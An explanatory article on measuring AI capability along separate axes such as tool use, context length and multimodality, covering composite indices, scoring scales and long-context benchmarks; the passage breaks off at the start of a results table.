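# Measuring AI capability along separate axes such as tool use, context length and multimodality

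## What a capability axis is

A capability axis is one respect in which AI systems differ and improve, measured separately from the others. AI systems are improving along several axes at once. Newer ones accept longer documents, operate web browsers and other software, take in pictures, sound and video as well as text, and learn from better-chosen data. Separate measurements help forecasters because most jobs require several abilities together, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another. Researchers disagree on how separate the axes are. If they all reflected one underlying ability, a single trend line would describe them all.

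### Two models with one overall score

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released eight weeks later, are about equally capable on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI fits to many tests. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives that model an ECI of 156, and its *GPT-5.2* gives the OpenAI model 155. The one-point difference means little because, in an earlier edition of the scores, Epoch AI put uncertainty intervals of nine to eleven points around each. The two models differ more on individual tests.

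| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (ECI) | 156 | 155 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 79% | 74% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 27% | 32% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 91% |
| Recall of facts (SimpleQA Verified) | 47% | 37% |
| Chess puzzles | 21% | 48% |

The table leaves out long agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals new faults. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability at these tasks by time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. METR estimates this horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and about six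 and a half hours for GPT-5.2.

The Anthropic model is well ahead on long agentic work, and the OpenAI model is somewhat ahead in mathematics. The mathematical lead is shakier because FrontierMath Tier 4 has only a few dozen problems, each worth more than two percentage points. An earlier pair of models shows a clearer gap in mathematics. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro have ECI scores of 152 and 151, but Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists Tier 4 scores of 5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 20% for GPT-5 Pro. The benchmark may also favor OpenAI, which paid for it and has access to many of its problems, including 28 of the 48 that were in Tier 4 when GPT-5.4 Pro took the test. However, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that this model did no better on the problems OpenAI could see, solving 25% of them and 55% of those Epoch had held back.

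The pattern extends to the wider Claude family. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared each Claude model's software engineering and math results with its general score. Most generations did better in software engineering than their general scores. The shortfall in math may be closing, since it was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Newer models can tie in the same way. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes its own weighted composite, and in the September 2026 version Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both score 53. Astra leads by 59.1% to 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through a computer's command line. It also leads by 33.2% to 26.2% on GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Each test carries a tenth of the weight, so each lead adds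 about 0.7 of a point to Astra's composite advantage. Fable 5.1 offsets these leads with higher scores on other tests, including one of scientific programming. The tie therefore depends partly on the weights, and a buyer who cared only about command-line work would rank Astra higher.

### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. It reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly a word or part of one. In the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a vast collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct token more probable. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on tasks whose outcome a program or a person can check, reinforcing successful attempts. Training data can include more than text. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 on text, code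 and images from the web, together with licensed material, user data and synthetic data (examples that other programs generated).

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio or video. A model that takes in more than one is multimodal.

In ordinary use, the model's adjustable numbers stay fixed. The model works from the user's instructions, any documents, and what it has written so far. All of this has to fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model accepts at once. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing GPT‑5.4* that GPT-5.4 has a window of one million tokens, enough for several long novels.

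By itself, a model can only produce tokens. To search the web or run a program, it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), which is the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and decides when it stops. When the model writes a request to run code, the harness runs the code and puts the result in the context window, where the model reads it before its next step. A score on an agentic task therefore measures the model and the harness together. METR tests harnesses on a small set of practice tasks and picks a suitable one before running the model six times on each task in the main set.

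Developers and outside evaluators compare systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The rule can matter as much as the tasks. AutomationBench-AA, a component of the composite from Artificial Analysis, has 657 business workflows. GPT-6 Astra scores 68.5% on it when each workflow earns partial credit for the objectives met, or zero if the agent breaks any rule it must follow. The same runs score 41.6% when only flawless workflows count.

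Benchmarks can also become saturated, which means the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Epoch AI explains that a wide range of abilities corresponds to much the same score near 0% and near 100%. GPQA Diamond is close to saturated, with a top recorded score of 97%. The equal 91% scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 are therefore weak evidence that they are equally good at science.

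### Access, ability and cause

The phrase "axis of capability" mixes three things that a forecaster has to keep apart.

Access is what a system accepts or receives, such as a million-token window, image input or a browser. A developer announces it on a specification sheet and can change it quickly by connecting a search engine or lifting a limit on file uploads. It sometimes costs extra; Willison noted, for example, that GPT-5.4 costs more per token once the input passes 272,000 tokens.

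Ability is what a system can do well with the access it has, and only testing can establish it. Suppose a model accepts one million tokens but answers questions about a document reliably only up to 200,000. If the next version accepts two million tokens and is still reliable only up to 200,000, access has doubled but ability hasn't changed. A chart of advertised context windows would show the doubling, and extending its trend would predict future advertised limits rather than future ability.

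The cause of an improvement may be more computing power in training, better algorithms or better data. Causes are hard for outsiders to identify because companies that keep their models closed publish little about how they made them. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose the size of GPT-5.4 or the details of its training.

Tool use, context length and multimodality each involve both access and ability. Data curation (selecting, filtering, mixing and rewriting a model's training data) involves neither.

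| | Access | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The harness offers a browser or a way to run code | The model finishes tasks with the tool that it fails without it |
| Context length | The model accepts a million tokens | Its answers stay accurate as the input grows |
| Multimodality | The model accepts images, audio or video | It answers questions that nobody could answer from the text alone |
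| Data curation | None | None of its own; it alters the scores in the other rows |

Access limits what a model can do. A model without image input cannot read a chart, however capable it is otherwise. But a model with image input may still read charts badly, or guess the right answer from the wording of the question without using the chart.

Data curation is a cause of capability, and researchers can measure it only by its effects. The direct way is to train two models that differ only in their data and compare their scores. Treating data curation as another ability leads to double counting. If a maths score has risen by ten points a year, and three of those points came from better data, a forecaster who extends the ten-point trend and then adds three points for expected progress in data has counted the same progress twice.

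### Why forecasters want separate axes

AI abilities are uneven by human standards and are usually described as "jagged". METR built its time horizons mainly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When it looked at other domains, it found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

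Differences of that size shift forecast dates by years. Suppose models can manage eight-hour tasks in software but only five-minute tasks in another field, a horizon about a hundred times shorter, and both horizons double every four months. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), so the other field reaches eight hours about 27 months after software did. A forecaster who used the software horizon for both fields would miss that date by more than two years, even with the right growth rate. If the growth rates also differ, the error keeps growing.

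Bottlenecks are another reason to measure capabilities separately. GDP.pdf, the document test on which Astra leads, has models combine evidence from text, tables, charts and footnotes across 100 files totaling 4,592 pages, and Artificial Analysis credits a task only when the answer meets every criterion. Suppose a simpler job of this kind requires a model to find the right passages in a long report, read a chart and run a calculation, and the model succeeds at these 95%, 50% and 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, it completes the job 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 45% of the time. Perfecting the search for passages raises this only to 47.5%, while raising chart reading to 95% brings it to 86%. The average of the three original rates is 80%, which doesn't show that the completion rate is low or that chart reading is the part to improve.

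Some of what a job requires may fall outside the axes that have good tests. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can check whether they succeeded, whereas most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. The horizon is also based on how long tasks take someone new to the project, who lacks the background knowledge of a long-serving employee.

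### Two explanations of why scores rise together

Despite this unevenness, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (1 would mean identical rankings), though comparing models released years apart inflates such figures. A single statistical component captures about half of the variation in scores. Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by Epoch AI, gives two possible reasons for this. "Claudiness" is his joking name for a smaller pattern in the scores, that of being good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics.

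The deep explanation is that one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem to have little in common. On this view, a developer can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. Early large language models gave this impression. They were trained only to predict the next token in fairly unselected web text, and this was enough for them to overtake specialised programs on one language task after another.

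The contingent explanation is that there are many unrelated abilities, and each needs its own work. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers have the money to work on all of them in parallel. Abilities have been separate in past AI systems too. AlphaGo surpassed the best human players of the board game Go but could not do anything else.

Burnham pointed out that, to a first approximation, benchmark scores look the same under both accounts. The difference would show when a developer shifts its effort from one field to another. Suppose a developer's models have gained ten points a year on a maths benchmark and ten on an agentic one, and the company now moves half of its mathematics team to agentic work. Under the pure form of the deep explanation, the two scores keep rising together, because progress in mathematics was never separate. Under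 the contingent explanation, the yearly gain in mathematics shrinks, perhaps to five points, and the agentic gain grows.

If the deep explanation is right, a forecaster could use one well-measured trend to predict progress even on axes with poor tests or none. As the shared ability grew, abilities that nobody had trained for would improve too, and weak spots in a job with several parts would tend to shrink without targeted work. Under the contingent explanation, the forecast also depends on budgets, because developers have to pay for every gain on every benchmark. Progress stays broad only while they can afford to work on everything, and a task that no developer has reason to pursue may hardly improve.

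Abilities that nobody deliberately trained would be the most informative cases. Burnham proposed finding a benchmark of something unusual that had not leaked into the training data, and checking whether its scores follow the general trend. But outsiders do not know what the training data contained, so they cannot tell what would be unusual for the models.

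## Choosing the axes and a scale for each

Forecasters can choose axes top-down, by starting from a theory of what abilities exist and finding tests for each, or bottom-up, by starting from what developers change or users need. Each axis then needs a scale, and the choice of scale can make the same progress look like a slowdown or an acceleration.

### Starting from a theory of abilities

Most top-down lists borrow from research on human intelligence. Over the past century, psychologists have given many different tests to large numbers of people and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. This work led to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle and, by the count in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026),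 over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory, adapts human tests for each, and gives each ability a tenth of the total score.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
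|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, but the scores for three of the ten abilities did not change. A system could reach 90 points and still be unable to retain what it learned last week. The total also depends on weighting the abilities equally, which Hendrycks and colleagues did to favor breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions of AGI, credits this one with fixing its ten domains in advance, so that nobody can drop a weak one after seeing the results. It also points out that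 the definition doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, relies on expert judgement instead of tests. Its AI Capability Indicators cover nine domains, including robotics and the handling of objects, and each has five levels, with full human ability at level 5. The OECD's experts rated the state of the art in November 2024, almost two years ago, at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory, and at level 2 for the other five domains. The ratings are close together partly because the experts wrote the lower levels to describe steps AI had already taken and the upper ones to describe steps still to come. The ratings also draw on different systems. The 3 for creativity is based on AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while the experts considered large language models typical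 of level 2.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, measured the tasks before the models. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual a task is and how much of it there is. A rubric for each scale describes levels from 0 (the task makes no such demand) to 5 and above. Their 2025 preprint of the same title gives the example of a story in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the reader must say where Sally will look for it. This task may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

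GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five human raters. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions and recorded how each model's success rate fell as demands rose. An ability of 4 on a scale means a model solves half of the questions at level 4.

These profiles can explain scores that seem to conflict. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both benchmarks are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's quantitative reasoning is at level 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2, while a typical OlymMATH Hard question requires about 4 or even 5 on some scales.

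The demand levels also help predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues score a predictor by how often it ranks a question the model solved above one it failed, so guessing would score 0.5. Their predictor averaged 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. They tested only text questions and older models, up to OpenAI's o1. The question set has few good items at level 5 or above, so the scales will need harder questions to separate stronger models.

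### Starting from what developers change or users need

None of the three lists includes tool use, although connecting a model to tools is one of the most common changes developers make. Tool use, context length and multimodality are bottom-up axes, and they suit experiments because a researcher can often change one and hold the rest fixed. But each may draw on several abilities. Answering a question about a long contract takes searching, reading and reasoning, so a model's effective context length (the input length up to which it stays accurate) depends on the task as well as the model.

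Choosing axes by what users need gives a different set. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and puts them on the same scale as the general index. If a model has a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, its mathematics results are what Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

Theory-based axes can serve users too. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) maps the OECD's indicators to occupations. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the measure compares the level AI has reached in each domain with the level an occupation requires, and a smaller gap means more exposure. Some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics and machine vision. Forecasts for warehouse work and legal work therefore need different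 axes, or at least different weights.

The ADeLe Team, which developed the demand scales, wrote in a later essay that the initial list matters little as long as researchers test how well it predicts results. Their *Nature* paper suggests the choice matters more, since the other taxonomies they tried had far less predictive power than their own 18 scales. Both positions support keeping an axis if it improves predictions on tasks that weren't used to build it.

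### What makes an axis usable

A usable axis needs a stated construct, meaning a description of the ability it is supposed to measure. "Tool use" is too vague for testers to know what to include or for readers to know which results count. A clearer description would be "completing office tasks with a spreadsheet and a browser, with no human help".

The tasks should also differ mainly in how much of that ability they demand. Zhou and colleagues turned this into two numerical tests. A benchmark is sensitive to an ability if its questions demand at least level 2 of it on average, with a standard deviation of at least 1, so that they range from easy to hard. It is specific if the average demand on every unrelated ability is below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks passed both tests for what its designers claimed to measure. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but largely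 tests whether a model can find the relevant details in a patient's notes.

Putting many tasks in one question can distort results in the same way. Suppose a model gets simple additions right 95% of the time, and a test puts ten of them in one question and gives credit only if all ten are correct. The model passes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The score has dropped by 35 points, although the additions are no harder.

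An axis needs room above the best system's score, and a saturated benchmark leaves little. For example, GPT-4o already scored 98.3% on the SAT questions in the ADeLe set.

Forecasters need a human reference to predict when AI will match people, and they have to specify which people. A well-educated adult and a specialist can score very differently on the same test. The ECI has no human reference, so it can rank models but doesn't measure how far any of them is from the level of a doctor or an engineer.

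### Percentages, log-odds and guessing

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Percentages are easy to read, but progress measured in them has to slow down near 100%. Log-odds have no upper limit. They are the natural logarithm of the success rate p divided by the failure rate, ln(p / (1 − p)).

On a log-odds scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is an increase of 0.41, while a rise from 90% to 95% is an increase of 0.75, nearly twice as large for half as many percentage points. In the first case the odds go from 1 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, and the log-odds from 0 to 0.41. In the second the odds go from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, and the log-odds from 2.20 to 2.94. This weighting makes sense if errors are what matters, because the first rise cuts failures by only a fifth and the second halves them.

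However, log-odds magnify noise near 0% and 100%. On a 100-question test, one more correct answer that lifts a model from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to its log-odds, which is more than it would gain from ten more correct answers near 50%. If the answer key has mistakes, a flawless model may never score above 97%, and tiny differences just below that ceiling will look like large differences in ability.

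Multiple-choice tests also have a floor. With four options, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected score is s = k + 0.25(1 − k), which rearranges to

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

| Raw score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 60% | 47% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 95% | 93% |

The correction for guessing matters most near the chance score, which is 25% on four-option questions. A rise from 40% to 60% is 0.81 in raw log-odds and 1.25 after correction. The correction assumes that the model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer. A model that can rule out two of the four options guesses correctly half the time, so the corrected score still overstates what it knows. Scores below 25% become negative after correction, and the analyst should usually treat them as zero.

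### One scale from many tests

A score on a single benchmark mixes how able the model is with how hard the questions are. Item response theory, which test designers use for human exams, estimates the two separately. In its simplest one-dimensional form, each test-taker has one ability θ, each question has one difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If ability θ equals difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and 88% if two units higher, and falls to 27% if one unit lower. The log-odds of a correct answer are θ − b, so an extra unit of ability adds one unit of log-odds on every question. Many applications also give each question a slope, because some questions separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply than others.

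Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function from the previous formula, C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score.

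Benchmarks can be placed on a common scale if some models have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose an older and a newer benchmark both have a slope of 1. On the older one, model A scores 27% and model B scores 73%. Their log-odds are −1 and +1, so B is two units more capable than A. On the newer one, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%, so C is two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, although A and C were not tested on the same benchmark, and the newer benchmark is two units harder than the older one. The formula also predicts that A would score about 5% on the newer benchmark. If that benchmark had a slope of 2, the same scores would put C only one unit above B. The real fit must also estimate the slopes, which requires many models with overlapping results.

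Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI has since raised the number of benchmarks to 41, and it gives a model an ECI only if it has results on at least four. The estimates are weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks, on which most models score close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

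The scores don't determine where zero should be or how large a unit is. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling both and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the zero and the unit by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the paper's raw units, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. If those two values are the anchors, a raw unit equals about 24 ECI points (20 / 0.84), and GPT-4, at 1.60 in raw units, is at 125.

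The ADeLe Team objects that an index like this depends on which models and benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new ones are added, so a model's value can change even when its own results have not. The ADeLe scales avoid this because their rubrics are fixed, but they depend on the judgement of whoever wrote the rubrics and of the model that applies them.

### The objection that capability has no meaningful intervals

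Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, because a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on it. Finishing places in a race are only ordinal, because they show who was faster but not by how much. Epoch AI claims that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is linear, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that neither the ECI nor any other measure of AI capability supports claims like this. A student who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but nobody would call her 50% better. He points out that the sizes of the gaps between ECI scores come from the choice of a logistic curve. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark data just as well, explaining about 87% of the variation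 against 86% for the logistic curve. A rise from 50% to 60% is twice as large as one from 90% to 95% on the straight line, but little more than half as large on the logistic curve.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem overall. He is more worried that benchmarks change along with the models. If testers bring in new benchmarks on which small differences in ability produce large differences in score, scores will rise faster even if capability grows steadily. The ECI can correct for this through the slopes, but only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, and Lewis doubts that they do.

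Ho and colleagues estimated that capability among leading models grew by 0.35 raw units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, a speed-up of 1.95 times. Lewis notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in the same year as a wave of new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The apparent acceleration could partly come from giving reasoning models the tests that suit them best. METR's time horizons show a speed-up at about the same date, and Lewis suspects a similar effect there because METR's suite also combines easier and harder sets of tasks.

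Lewis calls his case far from conclusive, since a real acceleration measured with steeper benchmarks would look the same. But the ECI evidence is not strong either. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and the speed-up they found in the real data fell just short of their threshold of two.

Better test design could fix part of the problem with the scale. If all the benchmarks had the same slope, one unit of capability would add the same log-odds of a correct answer on every one of them, so the intervals would have a definite meaning. But they would still only measure differences in answering benchmark questions, and usefulness in a job could rise with that ability along almost any curve.

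### What survives a change of scale

Forecasters can accept much of this objection and still draw conclusions that do not depend on the intervals. Suppose the best model each year gets the following scores on a fixed test.

| Year | Percentage | Log-odds | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 70% | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 85% | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| 2026 | 93% | 2.59 | 13.3 |

Progress is slowing when measured in percentages, with yearly gains of 20, 15 and 8 points. It is steady in log-odds, with gains of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.85, and accelerating in odds, with gains of 1.3, 3.3 and 7.6. All three columns describe the same results, so choosing between these descriptions requires a reason to prefer one scale.

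The models are in the same order in every column, and the best score crosses a given threshold in the same period. It passed 80% between the 2024 and 2025 tests, whether the chart labels that threshold 80%, 1.39 or 4. If a rival developer's models scored 60% in 2024 and 90% in 2025, they overtook the leader in that period on any scale that keeps the order.

Forecasts of future crossings are less secure. Converting an existing curve to another scale doesn't change its crossing date, but forecasters usually draw a new straight line on whichever scale they have picked, so the date depends on that choice. If the latest yearly gain continues in percentage points, the best model reaches 99% about nine months after the 2026 test, compared with about 28 months if the gain continues in log-odds.

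Even the ranking of systems can depend on the scale when a forecaster averages several axes. Suppose system X scores 50% on a tool-use test and 95% on a long-document test, while system Y scores 60% and 90%. Y has the higher average in percentages, 75% against 72.5%, but X has the higher average in log-odds, 1.47 against 1.30. Anyone who combines axes into one index therefore has to choose and defend a scale before saying which system is better overall.

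## Measuring long-context ability

A model's effective context length is the input length up to which its score on a given task stays above a chosen level. This can be far shorter than its context window. Llama 4 Scout has a context window of 10 million tokens, but Epoch AI estimated that its accuracy on a measure built from two benchmarks falls to 80% at 464 tokens.

### Drawing the curve

To measure the effect of length, a tester keeps the task the same and changes only the length of the input. Suppose the task is to answer a question using one paragraph of a report. The tester places that paragraph in inputs of 8,000 tokens (8K), 16K, 32K and so on, fills the rest with other text, and asks the same question each time. Plotting the score against input length gives a curve.

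Eight test lengths, each double the last, cover the range from 8K to about one million tokens (1M). Doubling also suits the way models decline. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at these lengths and found that most lost points at a roughly steady rate per doubling up to 128K. Beyond that, some continued to decline gradually and others dropped abruptly.

Here are invented scores for two models, in per cent.

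| Input length | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96 | 94 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Model B | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |

With the level set at 80%, model A has an effective context length of 64K, and model B has none because it scores below 80% even on short inputs. With the level set at 75%, A's effective length is about 76K and B's is at least 128K. Which model looks better depends on the level, so testers should report the whole curve. The curve also shows that model A's score falls 36 points as inputs get longer, while model B's errors are unrelated to length.

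Every point on the curve is uncertain. With 100 questions per length, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a drop from 80% to 75% between neighbouring lengths could be chance. Asking the same questions at every length helps, because differences in question difficulty then cancel out.

### Types of long-context task

In the simplest test, the needle in a haystack, a tester hides one sentence in a long text on other subjects and asks the model about it. Models now score close to 100%. Hong, Troynikov and Huber point out in *Context Rot* that the question usually shares words with the hidden sentence, so the model can find it by matching the wording.

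MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is harder than single-needle tests because it has several similar needles. The input is a long conversation in which a user requests many pieces of writing, including near-identical requests such as eight poems about rain. The model has to reproduce a particular one, say the third. OpenAI's version has two, four or eight needles. A model that finds every candidate but can't tell their order would pick the right one half the time with two needles and one time in eight with eight, so scores for different numbers of needles are not comparable.

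GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, tests whether a model can follow links. The input is a long list of one-way links between points named with random codes. The model must list either all the points a set number of links away from a starting point (a breadth-first search) or all the points that link directly to a given one (its "parents"). The search requires looking up more than one line, because each link leads to others elsewhere in the list.

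| Task type | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one item | Needle in a haystack | Choosing between similar passages |
| Finding one of several similar items | MRCR | Combining information from different passages |
| Aggregation, such as counting facts spread through the text | OOLong-Synth | Following an argument or a story |
| Following links | GraphWalks | The effect of length alone, since longer inputs mean larger graphs |
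| Real documents | LongBench-v2 | The curve, since testers cannot resize a document without changing the task |
| Code | LongCodeBench | Inputs below 32K, which are too short for a whole code repository |

### Padding, natural length and position

Padding a prompt with unrelated text is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of length. Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models this way, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, while keeping the question and the needle fixed. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question. All three work at Chroma, which develops retrieval for AI applications and so has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause problems.

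The content of the padding also affects the score. In one experiment, Hong and colleagues asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate and added distractors such as the best advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Even shuffling the padding's sentences changed the results. Two needle tests of the same length can therefore give different curves, so testers need to describe their padding.

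Testers should also vary where they place the evidence in the input. If it is always near the end, for example, they learn little about how the model handles the rest. Hong and colleagues tried 11 positions, only on the simple needle task, and found no notable differences. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which position did affect success.

Inputs that are naturally long are closer to real use, but they are often harder for reasons other than length. A longer contract has more clauses that can interact, and a larger GraphWalks graph takes more steps to search. If a model's score falls from 80% to 50% as the graph grows, the tester cannot tell how much of the drop comes from the extra tokens and how much from the extra steps.

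### What makes a long input hard

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) holds the input at about 128K tokens and changes other features to study their effect on difficulty. In the basic task, the model searches about 26,000 random strings of letters for five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. The table gives the percentage of 100 examples that each model solved at a high reasoning setting.

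| Version of the task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the five-word run | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find the run among eight scattered decoys | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Find the run with the decoys grouped beside it | 98 | 70 | 64 |

The longest run is the same five words as before, but the model now has to rule out every alternative. The decoys are runs with one neighbouring pair out of order. Scattering them through the list brought all three models' scores close to zero, while putting the same decoys next to the answer did not lower them. Jain and Velingker suggest that a cluster forms a distinctive region that the model can find and then check closely.

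The number of items to search also matters. With shorter strings, 60,000 fit into the same 128K tokens of input, and GPT-5.4's score on the basic task fell from 92% to 10%. In that comparison, the model could output up to 128K tokens. The table shows 62% for the same task because those runs had an output limit of 16K. Models often failed because they ran out of tokens before finishing, so a score can depend heavily on the output limit. Testers should keep that limit the same for every input length and report it.

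Random strings exaggerate the effect of decoys. When Jain and Velingker used words from real documents, scattered decoys lowered Opus 4.6's score only from 61% to 49% and left GPT-5.4's at 36%. The near-zero scores on the artificial lists are a poor guide to how models handle ordinary text.

### Eight abilities at eight lengths

ATLAS, the benchmark from Huang and colleagues, has 6,438 questions covering eight abilities. The three foundational abilities are retrieval (MRCR with eight needles), aggregation, and multi-step reasoning (GraphWalks). The five applied ones are answering questions from documents, learning from examples in the input, understanding code, remembering long conversations, and completing a "holistic" set of realistic tasks, which the researchers ran only at their original lengths.

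For each of the other seven abilities, ATLAS turns the curve into one number, the normalized area under it. With lengths ℓ₀ to ℓₙ and scores s₀ to sₙ, the formula is

AUC = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

Each interval contributes its average score multiplied by its width in tokens. This is the calculation for model A from the earlier example, up to 128K.

| Interval | Width (K) | Share of weight | Average score | Width × score |
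|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K–16K | 8 | 7% | 95 | 760 |
| 16K–32K | 16 | 13% | 92 | 1,472 |
| 32K–64K | 32 | 27% | 85 | 2,720 |
| 64K–128K | 64 | 53% | 70 | 4,480 |
| Total | 120 | 100% | | 9,432 |

Model A's AUC is 9,432 / 120 = 78.6. Model B scores 78 at every length, so its AUC is 78, almost the same as model A's despite their very different curves. The interval from 64K to 128K carries 53% of the weight because it covers 64K of the 120K tokens. If every doubling counted equally, model A would score 85.5, well ahead of model B. When ATLAS extends the range to 1M, the interval from 512K to 1M carries half of the weight, and everything up to 128K carries only 12%.

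Huang and colleagues tried two other weightings, and no model moved more than one place in the ranking. But both weightings multiplied the token widths by another factor, so neither gave every doubling of context length the same weight.

The overall ATLAS score is the harmonic mean of three category averages (foundational, applications and holistic), so a weak category lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Category scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an ordinary average of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54. The table gives overall scores for six of the models, with ranks in brackets. Decay is the percentage of the 128K score that a model loses when the range extends to 1M.

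| Model | Score up to 128K | Score up to 1M | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
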